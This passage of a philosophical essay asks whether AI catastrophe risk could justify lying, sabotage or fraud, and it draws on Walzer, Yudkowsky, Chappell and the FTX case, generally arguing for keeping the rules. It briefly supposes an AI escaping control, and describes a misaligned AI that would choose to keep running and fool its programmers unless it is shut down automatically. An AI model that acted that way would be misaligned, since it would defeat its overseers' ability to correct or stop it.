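Defenders have several answers. Cook would set the thresholds from people's considered moral intuitions and revise them as people thought more about the matter. Ellis thinks that even if everyone agreed on fifty, their agreement would be mysterious unless somebody could explain it. He reports that the most popular answer is that there is no exact number. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Alexander's main target, Michael Moore, argues that the most stringent obligation prevails. On this view, a duty to rescue people can grow stronger as their number rises, until it outweighs the duty not to torture.

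These answers are good enough for clear cases. Nobody knows exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but three are clearly too few and a million are enough. A Nazi victory was so far above any plausible threshold that Walzer didn't need to say exactly where the threshold was. With AI, people disagree about how much harm to count in the first place.

### Discounting for uncertainty

In Alexander's cases everyone knows that the bomb will go off, but it is uncertain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, deontologists have only recently begun to ask how constraints apply when outcomes are uncertain.

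One approach is to multiply each harm by its probability. A 1% risk of killing 8 billion people then counts as 80 million deaths, which passes almost any threshold. Threshold deontology therefore has the same problem as the stakes-sensitivity argument, which is that a tiny cut in the risk can justify a killing, even if we count only people alive today.

The opposite approach, counting a harm only if it is nearly certain and imminent, seems reckless because it ignores every danger that is less than nearly certain. Few people would board a plane with a one-in-five chance of crashing, and most would break some rules to keep their children off it. Under this standard, AI might never qualify as an emergency. Hinton's 10–20% is far from certainty, and a person can expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 without expecting a catastrophe to follow.

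We might instead pick a minimum probability, such as 10%. Whether we may break a rule then depends on how we group the risks. Suppose AI has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe by helping someone engineer a pandemic, and a separate 6% chance of causing one by escaping human control. Neither risk reaches the minimum, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 12%. We could therefore break a rule to prevent both catastrophes, but not to prevent either one alone.

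Walzer's treatment of the bombing suggests a better standard, which considers how much difference the act makes as well as how bad the threat is. He gives no numbers, but he supposes that without the raids the chance of defeating Germany would be radically lower. By this standard, a 20% risk of extinction might justify a terrible act that cut the risk to 5%, but not one that cut it to 19.999%.

A consequentialist will object that the smaller cut still saves 80,000 people in expectation. Ellis could also ask where between 5% and 19.999% the line falls. These are real objections, but the standard fits what most people believe about constraints, and it rules out nearly everything a lone rule-breaker could do about AI.

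Imminence is harder to apply. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will hit the Earth in ten years, and the only rocket able to deflect it must leave next month. The last chance to prevent the impact is imminent even though the impact itself is years away. People who believe the chance to prevent an AI disaster will soon pass make the same argument, and it would be unreasonable to tell them to wait until the disaster is imminent. The closeness of a danger seems to matter mostly because it leaves no time for alternatives and makes the danger easier to see. The AI case is different from the asteroid because nobody can calculate when an AI system will escape human control, or which month will be the last in which anyone can prevent it, the way astronomers can calculate an orbit.

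### Emergencies without an enemy

The philosopher Daniel Statman has observed that writers on supreme emergency usually have in mind a threatened community, a hostile group that threatens it, and extreme measures against members of that group. Britain in 1940 faced such a group, an enemy that wanted to conquer it, but a company that builds a dangerous AI system by mistake has no wish to hurt anyone.

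Per Sandin, another philosopher, tested whether the doctrine still works without the hostile group. He imagines a deadly new flu virus emerging among poor farmers who live very close to their pigs and ducks. The farmers know nothing about the virus, and there is no time to explain. A pandemic will almost wipe out our community unless we isolate them by force or make them take drugs with gruesome and sometimes lethal side effects.

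Sandin concludes that a version of Walzer's doctrine can extend to this case, since a plague, like an army, can destroy a community. But he doubts that the doctrine is defensible, with or without an enemy. Suppose we could save our own small community only by doing something that killed far more people, scattered so widely that no other community died out. Walzer seems to allow this because he gives such weight to the survival of communities.

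That objection matters less for AI, because human extinction would end every community at once. Sandin also raises a more relevant objection to Walzer's condition that we must not bring about an even worse disaster, asking how anyone could be confident of meeting it in the chaos of an emergency. The scientists who built the atomic bomb considered whether it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, but they could have been wrong. A government that rushes to build superintelligence before its enemies do takes a similar risk, without any comparable calculation to rely on.

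Orend also requires a reasonable chance of success, but Sandin doubts that this is really a prudential rule. If we face near-certain death from the flu and the only drug has a tiny chance of stopping it, it is prudent to try the drug. We should refrain because it's wrong to put the farmers in grave danger for a very small reduction in our own. In Sandin's view, most of Orend's rules are really moral rules, and they are good advice mainly for avoiding a supreme emergency.

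The question is also awkward for Walzer. Churchill said in 1940 that the bombers alone could bring victory, and Walzer comments that neither Churchill nor anyone else had a right to be so certain. Many experts now think the war might have ended sooner if the bombers had focused more on targets such as oil refineries.

### Deceiving the public about AI risk

Walzer, Orend and Sandin were writing about wars and epidemics. The two applications to AI that follow are not theirs, and they might disagree with the results.

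Suppose the staff of a research institute believe there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone within three years. Congress will vote next week on a bill to pause AI development and looks likely to reject it. The staff consider publishing a faked experiment in which an AI model copies itself out of a laboratory.

If their estimate is reasonable, the danger is easily grave enough, but it is less clearly imminent. Three years is a short time, but other informed people expect transformative AI to take decades, and next week's deadline is for a vote that Congress could hold again.

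The plan does much worse on Walzer's requirement that there be no alternative. He rules out the crime if there is even a reasonable chance that another way would work. The staff can publish real experiments, testify, campaign against hostile members of Congress and try again next year. Honest evidence has already persuaded some forecasters to shorten their timelines.

The lie isn't likely to succeed either. Other laboratories would try to repeat such an alarming experiment and fail. Congress could then repeal the pause, and the next researcher with a genuine warning would find it harder to get people to listen.

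A lie can't satisfy Orend's publicity rule, because nobody can announce a lie in advance and still deceive people with it. The rule matters because when a government has to say openly what it plans to do and why, other people can check whether the emergency is real. By lying, the institute's staff would take that check away from the people they want to save.

A defender of the plan might say that lying is a much smaller wrong than bombing a city, so a sliding threshold requires much less to justify it. That's true of many lies. Saving one life, for example, is enough to justify lying to a murderer at the door. But deceiving a whole country about the question it is trying to decide is far more serious than a private lie. And although a lower threshold reduces how much good the lie has to do, it doesn't make the lie any more likely to do good.

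The same conditions count against an AI executive who hides a dangerous test result because he thinks a delay would let a more reckless competitor win. He could show the result to a regulator and make that argument openly.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Sabotage by a state is closer to the cases Walzer had in mind, and some strategists have proposed threatening it to deter rivals. Suppose a government learns that a rival state will finish training an AI system in a month, and the government's own experts think nobody will be able to control the system. The government can ruin the training run with a cyberattack or destroy the data centre with missiles.

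The cyberattack might be justified without a supreme emergency. In a preface written in 2006, Walzer rejects preventive war but accepts some preventive uses of force short of war, such as the embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones that contained Iraq from 1991 to 2003. He would allow them against a brutal regime that has been aggressive or murderous before and may be so again. A cyberattack that spoils some computer files and hurts nobody seems closer to these measures than to preventive war.

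But not every rival is a brutal regime, and Walzer is more permissive about these measures short of war because they avoid war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. A government that sabotages a nuclear-armed rival can't count on avoiding those consequences. Walzer also says that leaders are not morally allowed to be optimistic about the harm a war would do when other people will bear the risks.

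The missiles would kill technicians and cleaners, even if the government aimed only at the computers. Walzer reserves "supreme emergency" for intentional killing of the innocent. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, thinks this is a mistake, and that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something they foresee will kill innocent people. If he is right, the government can't escape Walzer's conditions by saying it was only trying to hit a building.

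The loss of human control over AI would be grave enough for a supreme emergency. Falling behind in trade or military technology would not, although a government could easily confuse that with losing control of AI. A government would also have to judge how imminent the danger is from what its spies can learn about a secret project, and the scientists who feared a German atomic bomb overestimated how close it was.

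The government also has alternatives to try first. It could show the rival its evidence, propose mutual inspections or offer to stop its own project. If the rival is hurrying because the government is, then the government is helping to create the danger it cites as its excuse, as American leaders did in 1945. Walzer argued that those leaders should have tried to negotiate, and his argument would apply here too.

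An attack might gain only a few months. The rival could rebuild from copies of its software, in a better-protected place and with less time for safety checks. It could also retaliate in kind. Training an AI system isn't an act of aggression, so neither side meets the condition that Coleman finds in Walzer. If we drop that condition because an uncontrolled AI would threaten everyone, we face Waldron's question again, since the rival could attack the government's own data centres on the same grounds.

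All the conditions could still be met. The government might have strong evidence that the system will escape within weeks, and the rival might have refused inspections even after the government halted its own project. There might be good reason to think that an attack would stop the system permanently without starting a war. But a government with evidence that strong could publish it and ask other countries for help before attacking, as Orend's rules require.

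## The case for keeping the rules because of how people reason

The person who decides whether a danger meets Walzer's conditions usually already wants to break the rule. Some consequentialists consider this reason enough to keep the rule. They think even a person who cares only about consequences should not break a serious rule, such as the rules against killing, fraud and seizing power, merely because her own calculation favours breaking it.

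A man who feels fit to drive after four pints of beer has little reason to trust the feeling, because many people feel the same after four pints, including some who are about to crash. He should decide before the party to take a taxi home, and then take it however sober he feels at midnight. His only aim is to get home safely, and he is more likely to do that by following the rule than by trusting his judgment.

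### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky made this argument in his October 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. Revolutionaries tend to believe that they are morally better than the corrupt people in power, and then power corrupts them too, without their planning it. Yudkowsky guesses that we inherited this tendency from ancestors who sincerely believed they were seizing power for the good of the tribe, used it to benefit themselves, and had more children as a result.

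If he is right, people will tend to think "everyone would be better off if I took charge" whether or not it is true. Finding the thought convincing is therefore only weak evidence for it. Yudkowsky describes such a person as running on "corrupted hardware", meaning the human brain.

People can't detect this fault by introspection alone, because a biased judgment feels the same as a plain fact. This is why Yudkowsky words his rule oddly, telling people not to cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe even when doing so *would* benefit the tribe. If he had written "even when it seems to", every would-be ruler would answer that the benefit in his case was real.

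The argument is still consequentialist, since the reason for the rule is that people do less harm when they follow it. Yudkowsky imagines minds with the opposite fault, which overestimate how much they hurt others when they help themselves. They would be afraid to breathe in case they used up someone else's oxygen, and they would need the opposite rule, that the ends do not prohibit the means. An AI that judged accurately and wasn't prone to being corrupted by power would need neither rule. He says he wouldn't be alarmed if such an AI decided to sacrifice one person to save five.

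Yudkowsky offers no evidence in the essay for his evolutionary story, and such stories are easy to invent. But his conclusion requires only that people approve self-serving exceptions too often, whatever the cause. Psychologists can test that with experiments on judgment under pressure.

The argument is strongest when the rule-breaker would gain from breaking the rule. If a chief executive concludes that only his company can be trusted with superintelligence, and successfully acts on that belief, he will become one of the most powerful people in history. A saboteur who expects to go to prison has much less to gain, although she may enjoy thinking of herself as the person who saved the world.

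### How often an approved exception is genuine

An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence can be. A "tempting exception" is a case where breaking a serious rule looks as though it might do more good than harm. Suppose 1 in 100 tempting exceptions is genuine, and a fairly careful person approves 90% of the genuine ones and 10% of the false ones.

Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 tempting exceptions to a rule are genuine, and that someone judges nine cases in ten correctly, whether the exception is genuine or false. She approves 9 of the 10 genuine exceptions and 99 of the 990 false ones. Only 9 of the 108 exceptions she approves are genuine, so when she concludes that she should break the rule, she is wrong eleven times out of twelve.

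In general, if *p* is the share of tempting exceptions that are genuine, *t* the share of genuine ones she approves, and *f* the share of false ones she approves, the chance that an approved exception is genuine is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *p* and *f*, and hardly at all on *t*:

| Genuine exceptions | Approves if genuine | Approves if false | Chance that an approved exception is genuine |
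|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

So becoming better at rejecting false emergencies helps her a great deal, while becoming better at recognising real ones barely helps. If fear or hurry makes her approve 30% of the false exceptions instead of 10%, her chance of being right falls to 3%.

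Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and someone who thinks one in ten tempting exceptions is genuine can reasonably trust her conclusions much more. But she needs a reason to think so, and the strength of her feeling about the present case can't be that reason, because the calculation already includes it.

The risk of wrongly breaking a rule also grows with the number of people looking for exceptions. If twenty people independently consider the same unjustified exception, and each has a 10% chance of approving it, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. The person who acts on it is then likely to be the one with the worst judgment of the case.

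The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point about the rule against assassinating elected leaders in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026). An assassin may be wrong that the killing will do good. But even one who can predict the results correctly should know that many more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than really are. He can either suspect that he is one of the deluded majority or accept that the only stable arrangement is for nobody to act on such predictions, including the few people who would be right. The second reason would still apply to someone with perfect judgment, as long as other people couldn't tell that he had it.

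### Ethical injunctions

In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky argues for rules against doing something even when it seems to be the right thing to do. One of his examples is that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake than that the murder is right. He doesn't claim that exceptions never happen, but their possibility doesn't justify breaking the rule, just as the chance of winning doesn't make it sensible to buy a lottery ticket.

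Besides corrupted hardware, he gives a second reason for such rules. Some kinds of act are "black-swan bets", which usually turn out well but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. A charity that exaggerates its results may raise more money for years and then lose everything when a journalist finds out. Because the first few lies succeeded, its staff will have learned to think lying is safe.

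Readers naturally ask why they can't just redo the calculation to allow for bias and unexpected disasters, and then rob a bank, for example, if the robbery still looks worthwhile.

Yudkowsky answers, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" The man at the party can try to allow for the beer when he judges whether to drive, but he is using the same drunken brain to do it. Yudkowsky's own example is a half-finished AI whose programmers have given it a rule to shut down if it ever decides it ought to fool them. The shutdown has to be automatic because an AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably decide to keep running if it reconsidered.

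He also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always want looser rules. If they were correcting errors in what their parents taught them, some corrections should have made the rules stricter, as his own did. People had advised him to lie about the coming of superhuman AI to win more support. They never mentioned that a liar has to keep protecting the lie from every fact that could expose it.

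Even so, Yudkowsky doesn't endorse injunctions that hold in every possible situation. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman found them, believed their story that they were hiding from the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid thought about warning him but decided a warning might endanger the mission, so he thanked him and shook his hand. The ferry sank and eighteen people died.

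Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to criticise Haukelid. This looks like an exception to his own example of an injunction, but less of an exception to the argument against private calculation, because Haukelid's superiors in London had approved the sinking.

### Keeping the rules when you expect to die

By April 2022, Yudkowsky thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. In the post usually called "Death with Dignity", he proposed that people aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On this scale, doubling the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 is worth as much as doubling them from 1:1 to 2:1. A person can therefore feel that her work matters even when success is very unlikely.

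One might expect someone so pessimistic to think that anything is worth trying. Yudkowsky thinks the opposite, for several reasons.

If good people lie whenever they think it would help, nobody can rely on what they say, and they can no longer coordinate with each other or with anyone else. Desperate plans also tend to do harm, because the people who invent them dismiss every objection by saying we are doomed otherwise. He thinks that in a field as new and difficult as AI alignment, a plan that seems at first to have a 40% chance of working has almost no chance.

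He also objects to a habit he sees in desperate people. Someone learns an awful fact, says "if that's true we're dead anyway", and carries on as if it were false. She might get away with this once. If she does it three times, with assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, she is planning for a world that has less than a 1% chance of existing.

Yudkowsky hopes he is wrong about something important in a way that makes survival easier. If he is, people will need accurate beliefs, resources and other people's trust to take advantage of it. A campaigner who has spent three years deceiving Congress will have lost that trust by the time an unexpected opportunity arrives.

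This is a good answer to people who say they have nothing to lose. Even if the chance of extinction is 99%, the remaining 1% chance of survival saves 80 million living people in expectation, and a reckless act that halved it would lose 40 million of those expected lives. But an act that doubled the chance would save another 80 million. So the argument depends on Yudkowsky's claim that desperate people are more likely to do harm than good, which he bases on his experience of such people and not on systematic evidence.

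A reply called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but calls the talk of dying depressing and demotivating. Its title comes from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still save her. The disagreement is about how to stay motivated, and both metaphors are compatible with keeping the rules.

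### Hare's two levels

Philosophers had already worked out much of this without mentioning AI. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the utilitarian R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned growing up, such as telling the truth and keeping promises. At the critical level, they consider all the consequences to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them.

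Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could do all his thinking at the critical level. Yudkowsky's well-calibrated AI is much like this archangel. At the other extreme, Hare's "prole" could only follow intuitions. Real people are a mixture of archangel and prole, and they do their critical thinking badly when they are rushed, ignorant or personally involved.

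On this account, people should examine their principles when they are calm and then rely on them in a crisis. For example, an AI company can decide this year which test results would stop a release, instead of leaving executives to decide the night before a launch.

But Hare also said critical thinking should handle cases that our usual principles don't fit. Anyone making an emergency argument about AI will say that this is such a case, because nobody developed our principles with superintelligence in mind. That may be true, but people also have no experience estimating what happens when someone breaks a rule to stop superintelligence, so if the situation is so new that we should distrust our rules, we should distrust our calculations even more.

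### Naive and prudent utilitarians

Richard Yetter Chappell, a utilitarian philosopher, compares a naive utilitarian to an archer who aims straight at the target, ignores the wind and misses. A skilled archer points her arrow to one side because that makes her more likely to hit the target. In the same way, a prudent utilitarian respects people's rights because she knows that rough calculations in favour of violating them are usually wrong. Once she allows for this, the expected value of a violation is very low. Normally she won't even think of committing one.

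Chappell distinguishes this view from rule utilitarianism, which requires people to follow whichever rules would produce the most good in some possible world, even if making an exception would do more good in this one. His prudent utilitarian still wants to perform the best act each time, but she follows rules because she is bad at identifying that act directly.

He cites the philosopher J. L. Mackie's reasons for not calculating case by case. People often lack the time or the information. Their interests distort their judgment, and they may be too weak-willed to carry out the right decision. Other people will treat a justified exception as a precedent for unjustified ones. A practical morality must also not ask so much that nobody comes close to following it.

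Mackie put lack of time at the top of his reasons for relying on rules, whereas people who make emergency arguments usually give it as a reason to set rules aside.

Chappell and Yudkowsky both reject naive calculation. Chappell corrects the estimate for bias and then trusts the result, but Yudkowsky fears that a biased person will also get the correction wrong. It seems safer to follow Yudkowsky when the person calculating has a lot to gain, and Chappell when outsiders can check the figures.

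Some critics go further and say that utilitarianism recommends against its own acceptance, because people who mistakenly appeal to the greater good may do horrific things. In *The abusability objection*, Chappell (2023) questions whether this would count against the theory, since a theory could be true even if believing it was dangerous. But someone deciding how to train an AI company's staff has to consider what happens when the staff believe the theory, as well as whether it's true.

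### Karnofsky's warning about maximising

Yudkowsky and Chappell mostly worry that people will misjudge how to reach a goal, while Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried that they would choose the wrong one. In September 2022 he warned that effective altruism's aim of maximising the good is perilous because nobody knows exactly what "the good" is. A person who maximises one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, including things that turn out to matter.

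A government official who judges every AI policy only by its effect on extinction risk might accept permanent mass surveillance for a very small reduction in that risk. Even if his arithmetic were perfect and he had no wish for power, he would have left out the value of living in a free country.

In his essay, Karnofsky took comfort that most effective altruists were moderate people with many different values, who behaved much less extremely than they wrote. After the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX came to light two months later, he said this part would be much less reassuring if he were writing the essay again.

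### When keeping the rule is the selfish choice

People can deceive themselves into following rules as well as into breaking them. An engineer at an AI company might know that her managers have hidden a dangerous test result, but have signed a confidentiality agreement. She tells herself that promises must never be broken and that a regulator will surely notice. Staying quiet also lets her keep her salary, shares and friends. If a disaster followed, distrust of her own judgment would be a weak defence for her silence.

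This objection is correct up to a point. The corrupted-hardware argument applies to self-serving conclusions, and here the self-serving conclusion is to stay silent, so the engineer should be suspicious of her reasons for doing so.

A defender can reply that an employer's confidentiality agreement is very different from the rules against killing and fraud. If the engineer is wrong, a regulator she spoke to can investigate and close the case, but nobody can easily repair a data centre she wrecked. This reply is weaker where waiting would also do irreversible harm, as it would if the AI really were about to escape. But even then, the argument is a reason for her to get somebody else to look at the evidence, which she does by speaking out.

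### Why these rules and not others

It is suspicious that a theory about the evolution of the human brain recommends roughly the rules that respectable people already follow. Many past societies had rules that we now think were terrible. An American who helped a slave escape in the 1850s was right to follow his own moral judgment and break the law.

Yudkowsky answers that the rules aren't arbitrary, because intelligent people argued for centuries about the lessons of history. He adds that this inherited wisdom has limited power, and that he has had to make his own ethics much stricter than what he was taught.

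The way people reason is a reasonable argument for keeping the rules against murder, fraud and seizing power, since people have a long record of breaking them for noble reasons and causing misery. The same argument doesn't support obeying every law. A man who deceived officials to help a slave escape broke the law, but he didn't kill anyone or gain power over the person he helped.

The argument also doesn't forbid governments to use force. As a child, Yudkowsky got the idea from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that government is violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, he writes that he now sees an important distinction between two kinds of violence. A law against building superintelligence would ultimately rest on force, but not on one person's private calculation.

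Rules are harder to apply when other people are already breaking them. Scott Alexander tentatively concludes that people shouldn't do anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the rule against it has collapsed so badly that keeping it means losing to opponents who ignore it. Ukraine can therefore keep an army, even though the world would be better if no country had one. But a blogger shouldn't spread misinformation just because other bloggers do, since he can survive without it.

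Alexander acknowledges the weakness that people who want to break a rule will always find some sign that it has collapsed. An AI company that wants to skip a safety test can usually point to a competitor that skipped one.

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, argues that whether someone breaks a rule depends on what they believe. Two people can make the same false statement, and only the one who knows it is false has lied. The principle is clearly right about lying. A researcher who fakes an experiment is a liar, but one who sincerely and wrongly predicts a disaster in 2027 is not. Applying it to violence would be dangerous, because nearly everyone who attacks people for a cause sincerely believes they are defending someone.

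### When the stakes rise

If a rule matters only because it is useful, it seems a consequentialist should drop it once enough lives are at stake. In the worked example, one approved exception in twelve was genuine. At that rate, a person who cares only about expected lives should break the rule whenever a genuine exception would do more than eleven times as much good as a false one would do harm. If being right saves all 8 billion people and being wrong kills a thousand, she should break the rule.

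The weak point in this objection is the figure of a thousand, because the harm done by a false exception usually grows along with the good done by a genuine one. Suppose a genuine exception cuts the risk of extinction by one in 1,000, saving 8 million expected lives, while a false one frightens rival AI companies into hurrying and raises the risk by one in 5,000, losing 1.6 million. A false exception then does only a fifth as much harm as a genuine one does good. But since eleven out of twelve are false, breaking the rule loses 800,000 lives on average.

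That still leaves cases where a mistake would do little harm or the evidence is unusually good. Yudkowsky allows for such cases by declining to endorse absolute injunctions, and Chappell points out that moderate deontologists also make exceptions in extreme cases. In practice, a prudent consequentialist and a threshold deontologist may break the same rules at about the same time.

The prudent consequentialist advises someone who thinks she has found a real exception to get a second opinion from a person who doesn't share her biases. If that person is as accurate as she is and makes independent mistakes, their agreement raises the chance that the exception is genuine from 8% to 45%. A close colleague with the same fears helps much less. If he would approve half of the false exceptions she approves, his agreement raises the chance only to 14%.

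## The FTX fraud and what effective altruists concluded from it

In November 2022 effective altruists learned that Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their most important donors, had probably stolen billions of dollars, and many wondered whether their own ideas had encouraged him. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had promised to give away nearly all of his fortune. He called himself a utilitarian, meaning a consequentialist who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, and he seemed to be the kind of person Yudkowsky and Karnofsky had warned about.

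### How customers' money reached Alameda

Bankman-Fried controlled FTX, where customers traded cryptocurrency, and Alameda Research, a hedge fund that was FTX's largest customer. Parker (2026) sets out the trial evidence in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, written for the federal appeals court in New York. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges for Alameda into FTX's code, including a $65 billion line of credit. Some of the money that customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried told the public that FTX kept customers' money safe and didn't invest it.

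Then crypto prices crashed. Alameda's net assets fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money, and to send one lender a false balance sheet so that it would lend more. Customers' money also paid for political donations, property and unrelated investments. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX couldn't pay them and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

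In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. According to Bitcoin Magazine, the court found that FTX's customers had lost $8 billion, its investors $1.7 billion, and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. Kaplan ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion, the total of these losses.

Bankman-Fried lost his appeal on 12 June 2026. He had argued that he expected everyone to get their money back because Alameda owned more than it owed. The judges replied that he had defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money, however strongly he believed he could return it. He has since asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) quotes his claim that customers have been repaid "with substantial interest".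 The petition was still pending in late October, and EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) gave the government's deadline to respond as 16 November. He has also applied for a pardon, which President Trump has said he won't grant.

A court can treat the repayment as irrelevant, but a consequentialist has to consider it, and it does make the fraud somewhat less bad. But customers spent years without money that in some cases was most of their life savings. They got it back partly by luck, and the fraud had still exposed them to a terrible risk. By Bankman-Fried's own account, Alameda's $10 billion surplus shrank to almost nothing in the crash of November 2022.

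### What he said about lying and stealing

Ellison told the jury in October 2023 that Bankman-Fried thought the only moral rule that mattered was to maximise utility. He believed that utilitarian justifications for rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" "didn't work", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’*. Ellison said that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal over time.

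If Ellison is right, Bankman-Fried knew the utilitarian case for firm rules and rejected it. She had pleaded guilty and was testifying under a cooperation agreement, so she had a reason to emphasise his influence on her. But some of his own statements support her account.

Before FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper that there must be "some line" a business shouldn't cross, because otherwise it could do much more damage than good. When Piper reminded him of this conversation days after the collapse, he said that what he had told her was "not true, not really". She asked whether "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front, and he said a lot of it was.

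Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* at first took Bankman-Fried's messages as an admission that his effective altruism was mostly a front. In the comments, Eden Lin suggested that the front was instead his claim that you shouldn't do wrong for the greater good, in which case he could have been a sincere utilitarian. Another commenter, Joseph Rachiele, thought Bankman-Fried still believed that claim and was taking back only a point about how a disreputable business makes it harder to find partners for philanthropy. The messages are too short to show which reading is right.

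William MacAskill, who introduced Sam Bankman-Fried to effective altruism in 2012, doubts that Bankman-Fried was pretending to believe in it. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill points out that Bankman-Fried was already committed to its ideas at about twenty, before the movement was popular or even had a name.

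### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried was unusually open about how much risk he thought a utilitarian should take. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. The philosopher Avram Hiller, who quotes the exchange on Daily Nous, summarises Bankman-Fried's answer as yes, with a small caveat.

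Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After *n* rounds the expected number is 1.02ⁿ, but the chance that anything is left is only 0.51ⁿ:

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round succeeds | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
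| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |

Someone who cares only about the expected number will therefore play every round and almost certainly destroy everyone, as Cowen objected. Bankman-Fried replied that you might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence". The chance of winning twenty rounds in a row is about 1 in 700,000.

A donor can reasonably take more risk than an ordinary investor. A billionaire who spends his money on himself gets much less from his second billion than from his first, but if he buys bednets, the second does about as much good as the first, at least until he runs out of people who need them. So it can make sense for him to start a company that will probably fail. Hiller recalls Bankman-Fried giving FTX about a 20% chance of success and thinking it worth trying anyway.

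Cowen's game is ruinous because the player stakes everything on each round. A gambler who gets the same odds but bets only 2% of his money each time can't lose it all, and if he plays for long enough he will probably get richer. Hiller suspects that Bankman-Fried was in effect playing double or nothing with his companies, which would have made eventual bankruptcy inevitable. That may be right, but one bankruptcy in a market crash is weak evidence for it.

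A willingness to gamble doesn't explain why Sam Bankman-Fried gambled with other people's savings. Suppose he stakes $8 billion of customers' money on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all, and plans to give any winnings to charity. The expected gain is $160 million if we count only dollars, but the customers bear the whole loss and get none of the winnings. If losing also does more than about $330 million of other damage, for example to the charities that relied on him, the bet does more harm than good on average, though a person who leaves that damage out of the calculation will think he is doing good by stealing.

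### The connection with AI

Bankman-Fried's main concern at first was the suffering of animals in factory farms, and AI was not what brought him to effective altruism. MacAskill told him about "earning to give", taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried then went to work for a trading firm.

AI became important when Bankman-Fried began to give on a large scale. By the end of 2021 he planned to donate about $100 million over the following year, and many billions later. MacAskill became an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, a branch of Bankman-Fried's foundation that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risks. The fund's strategy discussions covered how much to spend on different causes and how to think about AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

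FTX had also bought a stake in Anthropic. Molly White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, reports that the stake became lucrative after the collapse and substantially helped to repay customers. Some victims therefore got their savings back because investors had become much more excited about AI.

These facts show that Bankman-Fried was willing to spend a lot of money on AI, but there is no known evidence that he took customers' money because he thought transformative AI was near. Ellison said he used the customers' money to repay Alameda's lenders, which a failing trader with no opinion about AI might also have done. The case is relevant to AI emergencies because of what he apparently believed about rules and risk, and he could have believed the same things while giving all his money to animal charities.

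### A calculated crime or an ordinary one

Within days of the collapse, MacAskill tweeted that if Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He said that the movement had for years emphasised honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints, and that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. He also said he would be ashamed if the goodwill attached to his ideas had helped make a fraud look respectable.

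By April 2024 he had spent much of his time trying to work out what had happened. He told Clearer Thinking that he had wondered whether the trial would reveal a spreadsheet called "cost-benefit analysis of fraud". It didn't, and he came to think the fraud wasn't a carefully calculated plan. The best explanation he found was in *Why They Do It*, a book on white-collar crime by the Harvard professor Eugene Soltes. Soltes found that executives who commit fraud have rarely weighed the costs and benefits. They do something borderline, get praised for the results, and carry on. Their victims are far away and look like numbers on a screen, so the executives don't feel the revulsion they would feel at punching someone.

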